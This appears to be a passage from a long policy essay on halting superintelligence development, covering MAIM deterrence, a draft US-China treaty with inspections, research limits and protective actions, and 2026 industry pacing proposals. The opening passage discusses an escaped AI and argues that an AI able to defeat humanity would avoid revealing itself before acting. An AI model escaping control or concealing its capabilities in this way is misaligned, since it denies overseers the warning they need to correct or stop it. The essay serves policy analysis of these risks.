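An escaped AI would do more to produce a halt, because it would threaten both countries at once and neither could blame it on the other's hostility. *Will there be warning shots?*, an online supplement to the book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, gives a reason not to rely on such a warning. An AI capable of defeating humanity would not make clumsy mistakes that gave people time to stop it, so a warning would almost certainly come from a much weaker system. Companies could then blame whoever misused that system and ask for permission to build a better AI for defence.

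MIRI's list of further candidates includes AI finding weaknesses in widely used cryptography. The obvious response would be to switch to stronger cryptography, which would make the world more resilient without slowing AI development. The August study warns that this kind of response can weaken a backlash.

### Consent and disagreement about risk

In the March 2025 LessWrong thread, Julian Bradshaw took the proposal to mean that neither power could build superintelligence without the other's implicit consent. If each can stop the other's project, either can succeed only if its rival allows it. The standoff would then be a crude form of joint decision-making, even before anyone signed a treaty.

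Ben Livengood replied that states with different estimates of the risk of catastrophe will not cooperate. A simple calculation shows the difficulty. Suppose two governments each expect to gain 100 from a superintelligence that they build together if it goes well, and to lose 900 if it ends in catastrophe. Building it is worthwhile on average if the chance of catastrophe is below

100 / (100 + 900) = 10%

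A government that puts the risk at 2% expects to gain 80 and wants to go ahead, while one that puts it at 30% expects to lose 200 and wants to stop. Both may be acting reasonably, and neither can prove the other wrong.

Livengood's objection is stronger against a negotiated halt than against Bradshaw's reading, because a halt needs both governments to agree, while a veto needs only one to object. If the worried government can and will sabotage the project, it stops. But the confident government may doubt that the other is sincerely worried and treat the sabotage as an attempt to hold it back. A veto also gives no protection if both governments are too confident. If each put the chance of disaster at 2%, both would consent, even if the true figure were 50%.

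Governments can cooperate even if their estimates of the risk differ. In the example, a government that puts the chance of catastrophe at 15% and another that puts it at 60% would both prefer to stop. Shared evidence could therefore be enough if it raised each government's estimate above the threshold for stopping, which is why warning shots and joint testing of AI systems matter to the negotiation. Barnett and Scher consider winning over key decision-makers the hardest part of building an Off Switch.

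Another commenter, mikko, used the phrase "mutually assured cooperation". It suits an agreement in which each state keeps to the limits because it can see that the other is doing the same. Under such an agreement, a government unsure of the danger would at least know that being careful was not making it fall behind.

### Whether threats help the negotiation

Hendrycks and Khoja think deterrence can push reluctant states into arrangements that benefit everyone. But threats could also make a state less willing to let its rival inspect anything.

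An invented example shows both effects. Suppose a government values a race at 50 and an inspected halt at 20, so it races. Its rival then threatens sabotage, which has a 50% chance of stopping the project and would cost the government another 10. The race is now worth

0.5 × 50 − 0.5 × 10 = 20

But inspectors would learn where the government's data centres are and how they work. Because the rival is openly hostile, the government now sees a 30% chance that it will use this knowledge in an attack that costs 50. The halt is now worth only

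20 − 0.3 × 50 = 5

Suppose also that a share in the benefits of existing AI would add 20 to the value of a halt.

| Rival's offer | Value of racing | Value of a halt | Choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 50 | 20 | Race |
| Shared benefits | 50 | 40 | Race |
| Threat | 20 | 5 | Race |
| Threat and shared benefits | 20 | 25 | Halt |

The threat works here only when combined with the benefits. A believable guarantee that the rival would not misuse the inspections would also help, because it would restore the 15 points that the halt lost. Monitoring methods that reveal little, such as limits on the traffic between chips, make such a guarantee easier to believe. In his essay for MIRI, Abecassis similarly wants researchers to study strategies that offer rewards and credible assurances of shared benefits alongside threats.

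Iran's nuclear programme, which Hendrycks and Khoja use as their comparison for MAIM, is a mixed test. The Stuxnet attack damaged Iranian centrifuges around 2010, and Iran then installed many more. In 2015, after heavy economic sanctions, it accepted limits and inspections in return for sanctions relief. Pressure and reward together produced this agreement, though it is hard to say how much the sabotage contributed. However, a state has little reason to comply again if the threat returns after it has complied. The United States withdrew in 2018 and restored its sanctions, Iran gradually stopped observing the limits, and by 2026 American aircraft were bombing the country.

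A superpower would be harder to pressure than Iran because it could threaten equal harm in return. That symmetry might make an agreement easier in one respect, since both sides would be giving up the same threat. *Against racing to AGI* suggests that deterrence could buy time for alignment research and for society to adapt, provided it does not undermine cooperation, but finds it unclear whether deterrence would raise or lower the risk from misaligned AI. For instance, if threats drove projects into hiding, AI development might slow but also become harder for outsiders to check, leaving the two governments with less evidence on which to base a halt.

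## What a negotiated halt would keep of deterrence

The fullest proposal for a halt is the draft treaty of November 2025, which Abecassis wrote with Aaron Scher, Peter Barnett and Brian Abeyta. It follows his advice to draw the red line early and keeps force in reserve. Scher and colleagues expect some governments to want superintelligence regardless of the danger, and in their commentary they call the threat of action against such governments "core to the effectiveness of the agreement".

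### Founders and governing bodies

The United States and China would found the coalition and make up its first Executive Council. The Council would set policy, approve inspections of suspected sites and appoint the director of a Coalition Technical Body, whose staff would track chips, monitor data centres and decide which research is too dangerous. Other states could join the coalition, and the Council could invite some of them into its discussions, but they would have no vote unless it made them Council members.

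The Council would act only by consensus, and either founder could veto the technical body's decisions. Since AI may change faster than two rival governments can agree, the director could change some rules immediately, including the limits on training and the boundaries of banned research. These changes would lapse after 30 days unless the Council approved them.

Taiwan makes most of the world's AI chips, but China does not recognise it as a state. Taiwan already accepts international inspections of its nuclear facilities without belonging to the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, and Scher and colleagues suggest a similar arrangement for AI.

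### What the treaty would forbid and permit

Each member would promise not to build superintelligence or let anyone in its territory build it. On its own, this promise would be as hard to enforce as MAIM's threat against "destabilizing" projects, because outsiders cannot tell what a project will produce. The drafters therefore include a legal presumption that any unauthorised AI development exceeding the training limits is an attempt to build superintelligence, whatever the developer intended. A company that secretly trained a large medical model would be treated like one trying to build superintelligence, even though it could have asked for an exemption. An accusing government would have to prove only that the company had exceeded the limits.

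Under the treaty, training runs just below the banned size would need written approval from both American and Chinese inspectors at the site. An American company could train a medium-sized model only with a Chinese official's signature, and a Chinese company would need an American official's. Julian Bradshaw read MAIM as giving each power an implicit veto over the other's superintelligence. The treaty would make that veto explicit and extend it to much smaller models.

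Members would have 120 days to bring their larger clusters of chips into declared sites. Owners would keep their chips but would have to switch them off if inspectors could not verify how they were used. The Council could also cap how many AI chips factories make each year, so that no state could build up a stockpile and then leave.

Gathering the chips in known places also serves deterrence. If a state breaks the treaty, its rivals know where its hardware is, and Scher and colleagues point out that expecting to lose that hardware strengthens deterrence by denial. Hendrycks and colleagues want a similar vulnerability, but they would also move data centres to remote places. The treaty doesn't require this because its drafters think a data centre can usually be shut down without much harm to people nearby.

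### Restrictions on research

Scher and colleagues admit that restricting research is normally a bad idea. They think it is necessary here because better methods would weaken the limits on training, sometimes suddenly. They cite an estimate that the transformer, the design behind today's language models, by itself cut the computing needed for a given result about sevenfold, equivalent to roughly two years of ordinary progress. An approach unlike today's might need few chips from the start.

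The treaty would restrict research on four subjects:

- more powerful or cheaper ways to train general-purpose AI;
- methods for spreading training across many sites;
- the manufacture of AI chips;
- the design of more efficient AI chips.

The technical body would class some kinds of research as controlled and others as banned. Governments would have to monitor controlled research and open it to review. Nobody could carry out, fund, teach or publish banned research. Work on particular applications, such as drug discovery, climate models or robots for specific tasks, would remain legal. Research would sometimes be hard to classify, since a more efficient way to train a model of proteins might also be a more efficient way to train a language model. Researchers could ask the technical body for a ruling, but it could change its classifications later.

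Inspectors would enforce these rules mostly by keeping track of people. Scher and colleagues estimate that the leading AI companies employ about 5,000 researchers, of whom perhaps a few hundred are critical to frontier work. American and Chinese officials could interview former AI researchers, check where they now work and place auditors in organisations likely to break the rules. Whistleblowers and their families could claim asylum abroad. Rewards also have a precedent. From 1994 the International Science and Technology Center paid former Soviet weapons scientists to do peaceful work so that they would not sell their skills elsewhere. Scher and colleagues acknowledge that a few people pursuing a new approach on ordinary computers could still escape notice.

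### From suspicion to response

If a whistleblower reports a hidden cluster of chips in a member state that has no seat on the Council, another member can demand an explanation. The suspected government has to acknowledge the demand within 36 hours and provide the explanation within five days. If the explanation is unconvincing, the Council can order what the treaty calls a challenge inspection. The government then has 24 hours to let the inspectors in, and meanwhile other states may watch the site and search vehicles that leave it.

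If the Council decides immediately, inspectors could be inside a suspected site in about a week. A hidden cluster of 10,000 H100s would need nearly four months to train a model as large as the frontier models of 2025, so the procedure is fast enough if the warning comes early.

When the Council finds a violation, it can impose stricter monitoring, make the state give up hardware or call for sanctions. It can also recommend what the treaty calls protective actions, which include sabotaging AI development by cyberattack, seizing chips and destroying AI hardware by military force. Outside emergencies, states have to try milder measures first.

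| Rung of the MAIM ladder | Under the draft treaty |
|---|---|
| Espionage | Stays, with inspectors, declared sites and whistleblowers added |
| No equivalent | Demand for an explanation, then an inspection at short notice |
| No equivalent | Trade and asset restrictions, visa bans, appeal to the UN Security Council |
| Covert sabotage | A last resort, which the attacker has to announce as soon as security permits |
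| Overt cyberattack | A last resort, with a public statement of the target and the conditions for stopping |
| Physical strike on a data centre | A last resort, on the same terms |
| Attack on targets unrelated to AI | Not allowed |

The public statement would tell the victim who had attacked and why, which MAIM's early, limited attacks might not do. The attacker would have to stop once the coalition had verified that the threat was gone. Members would also agree in advance not to retaliate against "measured" protective actions. They might not keep that promise after a real attack, because a government that had just lost a data centre could easily deny that the action was measured.

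Leaving out the top rung matters because Abecassis feared that MAIM would come to rely on violent punishment. The treaty's main punishment is economic, but Scher and colleagues concede that sanctions did not stop North Korea from building nuclear weapons, and the hope of superintelligence might make a government even more stubborn. The treaty therefore depends mostly on denial, meaning the coalition's ability to find and disable a violator's chips.

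The milder measures also take time. Sanctions on Iran took years to produce the 2015 nuclear deal, while a state that already had frontier models and enough chips might break out in months. The treaty lets states skip the milder measures in an emergency. In a breakout like this, the most dangerous case, governments could therefore move from an inspection straight to sabotage or a strike, much as they would under MAIM.

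### When the suspect is a founder

The procedure works much less well if the suspect is China or the United States. Because the Council acts by consensus, China could block an inspection of its own sites, a finding that it had broken the treaty, or a call for sanctions. The United States could do the same. The drafters modelled the inspections on the Chemical Weapons Convention, but under that convention an inspection goes ahead unless three quarters of the executive council votes against it.

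Scher and colleagues rely on other safeguards between the founders. Each would run its own verification through its intelligence agencies, receive all of the technical body's data, and have inspectors at the other's declared sites. If these produced evidence of cheating, the remaining remedy would be protective action, which the treaty lets a state take without asking the Council first. The Council would review the action afterwards, but the attacker could block a ruling against itself there too.

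Between the two superpowers, the treaty would ultimately leave each to decide alone whether to sabotage the other, as MAIM does. Each would have much better information for that decision, because it would have years of inspection records and could treat a blocked inspection as a warning. The drafters could narrow the gap by letting an inspection go ahead unless both founders objected.

Withdrawal raises the same difficulty. A departing state must give 12 months' notice, during which it must hand over or disable its large clusters and its equipment for making advanced chips. It remains subject to protective actions after it leaves. A superpower that had decided to leave would be unlikely to disarm first, so the clause mainly establishes when the others may act. Scher and colleagues mention stronger options, such as switches that let each founder shut off the other's chips, but leave them out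 of the draft.

### Comparison with Yudkowsky's moratorium

In a 2023 TIME article, Yudkowsky called on governments to shut down every large cluster of AI chips, with no exceptions for themselves or their armed forces. The treaty is milder, since data centres could keep running existing AI services and military sites could negotiate less intrusive checks. Yudkowsky also wanted the ceiling on training to fall as methods improved, whereas the treaty is meant to stop methods from improving and would let the technical body set the ceiling.

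Yudkowsky's proposal and the treaty are closer on force, since both would allow an air strike on a data centre in a country that had never joined. Yudkowsky wanted governments to fear a breach of the moratorium more than a war between states, and to accept some risk of a nuclear exchange to prevent large training runs. The treaty adds conditions, including that any action be necessary and proportionate.

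But proportionality depends on how bad the alternative is. A footnote in the draft compares a single superintelligence built by a non-member to a mass thermonuclear exchange. A government that took the comparison literally could call almost any strike proportionate, even one that carried a serious risk of nuclear war. The treaty limits force mainly through procedures such as inspections, milder measures and public statements, and an emergency weakens these.

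### States that stay outside

If only the coalition stopped, the more cautious countries would slow down while the more reckless ones caught up. In *Would ASI development in non-party states undermine a nonproliferation agreement?*, MIRI answers this objection with rewards for members and pressure on outsiders. Members could use the coalition's computing clusters for approved purposes, and richer members would help poorer ones pay for monitoring. Outsiders would lose access to AI chips and the machines that make them, and members could refuse to import AI services from them.

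The pressure depends on the small number of companies that can make advanced chips. American firms, above all Nvidia, design most of them, and the Taiwanese company TSMC makes nearly all the processors. Only the Dutch firm ASML supplies a machine essential to the process, and three Korean and American companies dominate the market for the specialised memory. A coalition that included these countries and China could keep nearly everyone else from making such chips.

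| Control over | What the coalition could do | What it could not do |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | Stop selling AI chips to outsiders and wait for their old ones to wear out | Remove the chips they already own, or be sure of stopping smuggling |
| Factories | Watch the few plants that make advanced chips and withhold their equipment | Stop a large industrial power from slowly building its own supply chain |
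| Cloud access | Prevent outsiders from training models on chips they rent from members | See what outsiders run on their own chips |

Scher and colleagues think smugglers had probably brought between 100,000 and a million H100s into China by 2025, despite American export controls. If China joined the agreement, smugglers would lose their largest buyer, and the agreement would gain a government able to police the trade. Without China, the plan would fail, since China also makes its own AI chips.

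Waiting for an outsider's chips to wear out works only if the outsider's methods improve slowly. A state that loses a fifth of its chips each year can still achieve more each year with the rest if its methods improve by more than 25% a year, because 0.8 × 1.25 = 1. If its methods improved threefold each year, the older estimate for the whole industry, it could do about 14 times as much after three years as at the start. MIRI expects a state with few chips to need many years to cancel out the coalition's advantage. This is reasonable, since the industry's gains came from companies with enormous computing power and thousands of researchers, but it would be less reasonable if some of those researchers moved to such a state.

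The coalition would also try to keep AI researchers at home. MIRI suggests paying former AI developers to do safer research, discouraging travel to hostile states and making researchers who do banned work abroad liable to arrest. If an outsider still came close to superintelligence, members would move from sanctions to cyberattacks and then to seizing or disabling its hardware. MIRI accepts that a pause cannot remove the risk entirely without worldwide membership.

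### A defensive alliance against superintelligence

MIRI's *The Coalition* (2025) explains why rivals might accept such a treaty by comparing it to military coalitions that formed against a common enemy. The Western Allies fought alongside the Soviet Union in the Second World War, and the Chinese Nationalists and Communists suspended a civil war to fight Japan. In MIRI's scenario, one of the two founders is fairly sure that superintelligence would kill everyone, and the other has enough doubt to hesitate.

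The comparison also explains why the treaty goes beyond deterrence. An alliance such as NATO exists to deter an attack, while a wartime coalition exists to defeat an enemy. MIRI argues that some governments and companies want superintelligence too much to be deterred, so the coalition has to make it impossible for them to build it. The nonproliferation part of Hendrycks and colleagues' strategy keeps dangerous AI away from terrorists while the great powers continue to develop it, but the treaty would stop the great powers too.

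MIRI concedes that superintelligence is a less obvious enemy than an invading army. The threat could also come from a member of the coalition, so members would have to inspect one another, which the Allies did not have to do. The comparison with wartime coalitions explains how the halt might begin better than how it would last, because such coalitions are short-lived. MIRI lists seven, from the Greek league against Persia to the campaign against the Islamic State, and none lasted more than ten years. The Chinese parties resumed their civil war soon after Japan's defeat. The halt might have to last for decades, and in that respect the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty, in force since 1970, is a more encouraging precedent.

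### Objections and replies

The treaty needs an agreement between Washington and Beijing that neither government has sought. Scher and colleagues sketch a gradual path to it that starts with a joint declaration and a promise not to be the first to use AI in cyberattacks on power grids, banks, hospitals or elections. The two governments would then open secure channels, tell each other about major training runs and exchange confidential reports on their most powerful systems. They would test verification before accepting limits. The warning channel that Washington and Beijing reportedly agreed on in 2026 is an early step on this path. In its 2026 summary of the treaty, MIRI adds that a surge of popular support for regulating AI could supply the missing political will.

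A halt already has some public support. Scher and colleagues cite a statement from late 2025 in which tens of thousands of people called for a ban on superintelligence until scientists broadly agreed that it was safe and the public strongly supported building it.

Many countries would also ask what right two governments have to regulate the rest of the world. The Council could amend the treaty without the other members' consent, and members could use force against states that never signed. Scher and colleagues reply that a small Council can act quickly, that it can admit other powers, and that an uncontrolled superintelligence would threaten every country, whether or not it had signed. These arguments justify stopping a dangerous project better than they justify denying other countries a vote. A larger Council with majority voting would be fairer, but the founders would probably refuse to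 let other countries outvote them.

An authoritarian government could misuse the treaty's monitoring, a risk Barnett and Scher also acknowledged with the Off Switch. Scher and colleagues likewise think the present course is worse, because a company that built a superintelligence and controlled it could give one to ten people unrivalled power. They suggest narrow legal powers and shared control as safeguards.

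*The Artificial General Intelligence Race and International Security* (2025), a collection of papers from Perry World House, a University of Pennsylvania policy centre, calls traditional arms control ill-suited to human-level AI. Its alternatives include an "AI cartel" that would separate military from civilian uses. That separation would do little to address MIRI's main worry, since a civilian system could escape human control just as a military one could. Scher and colleagues borrow heavily from arms treaties, but they cite them as evidence that states can accept such measures, not that the measures would work for AI.

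Protective actions might start the war that the treaty is meant to avoid. The drafters answer that states would consider sabotage and air strikes anyway if they feared a rival's superintelligence, and that written rules make misuse less likely. This is a good argument for having rules. As examples of force, the drafters cite the Israeli and American strikes on Iran's nuclear sites in June 2025 and the bombing of Iraq in 1998. These are less reassuring, because neither country had nuclear weapons to retaliate with.

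A long halt would also delay any benefits of more advanced AI. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), Dario Amodei, who runs Anthropic and so has a commercial interest in AI development, wrote that AI could cure most major diseases within five to ten years. If he is right, many people would die during a halt of several decades from diseases that AI could have cured. Scher and colleagues reply that narrow medical systems would remain legal, and that faster progress would not justify even a 10% chance of human extinction. No one knows whether narrow systems could deliver most of the medical benefits.

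The halt would also hinder safety research, because alignment researchers could not study more capable models or use them as assistants. Scher and colleagues doubt that early human-level systems would be both able and trustworthy enough to solve alignment, while stronger ones would be more dangerous to build. They accept that a pause of about five years might reduce the risk substantially, but they want a treaty that can last for decades. Leaders could end a long treaty early, whereas they might struggle to extend a short one.

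### The proposals of late 2026

By late 2026, people inside the AI companies were asking for slower development. In July, more than 1,100 AI company employees signed the open letter *Pacing the Frontier*, which asked the American government to support an international effort to build tools for deliberately pacing automated AI development. These tools would overlap with the verification methods the treaty needs, but the letter did not ask governments to stop anything now.

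In September, Amodei called for slower gains in AI capabilities so that safety work could keep up. Karpf (2026) reports in *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* that Sam Altman of OpenAI and Elon Musk of SpaceX responded favourably. Karpf agreed that commercial competition was dangerous but objected to letting the industry police itself, especially under a plan from the company that was winning the race.

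The November sequel, *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (Amodei, 2026), gives government a larger role. It proposes laws requiring risk assessments, outside testing and evaluators inside the companies. Government could block risky training runs, and a developer would have to wait perhaps 60 to 90 days before using a much stronger model to help build the next one. It opposes a general pause. Amodei also disclosed a training delay at Anthropic, according to *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay* (Lotz, 2026).

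Mowshowitz (2026), in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, describes the waiting period as a speed limit meant to prevent full recursive self-improvement, another name for an intelligence recursion. Amodei would thus use law instead of threats to restrain the activity that Hendrycks and colleagues set as their red line. His limit is far looser than the treaty's. Even a 90-day wait would allow up to four such steps a year, while the treaty would ban training new frontier models altogether. American legislation would also not bind China or let Chinese officials check that American companies were obeying it.

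The British proposal, by contrast, has wide membership and weak limits. On 30 November the UK Prime Minister's Office announced that Andy Burnham would use Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027 to seek a "Manchester Compact". It would cover human oversight of AI, disclosure of risks and incidents, independent checks and beneficial use. Both of the treaty's founders belong to the G20, so the compact could serve as the joint declaration that starts Scher and colleagues' path. As announced, it sets no ceiling on training or chips, so a government could honour it while still racing to develop AI.
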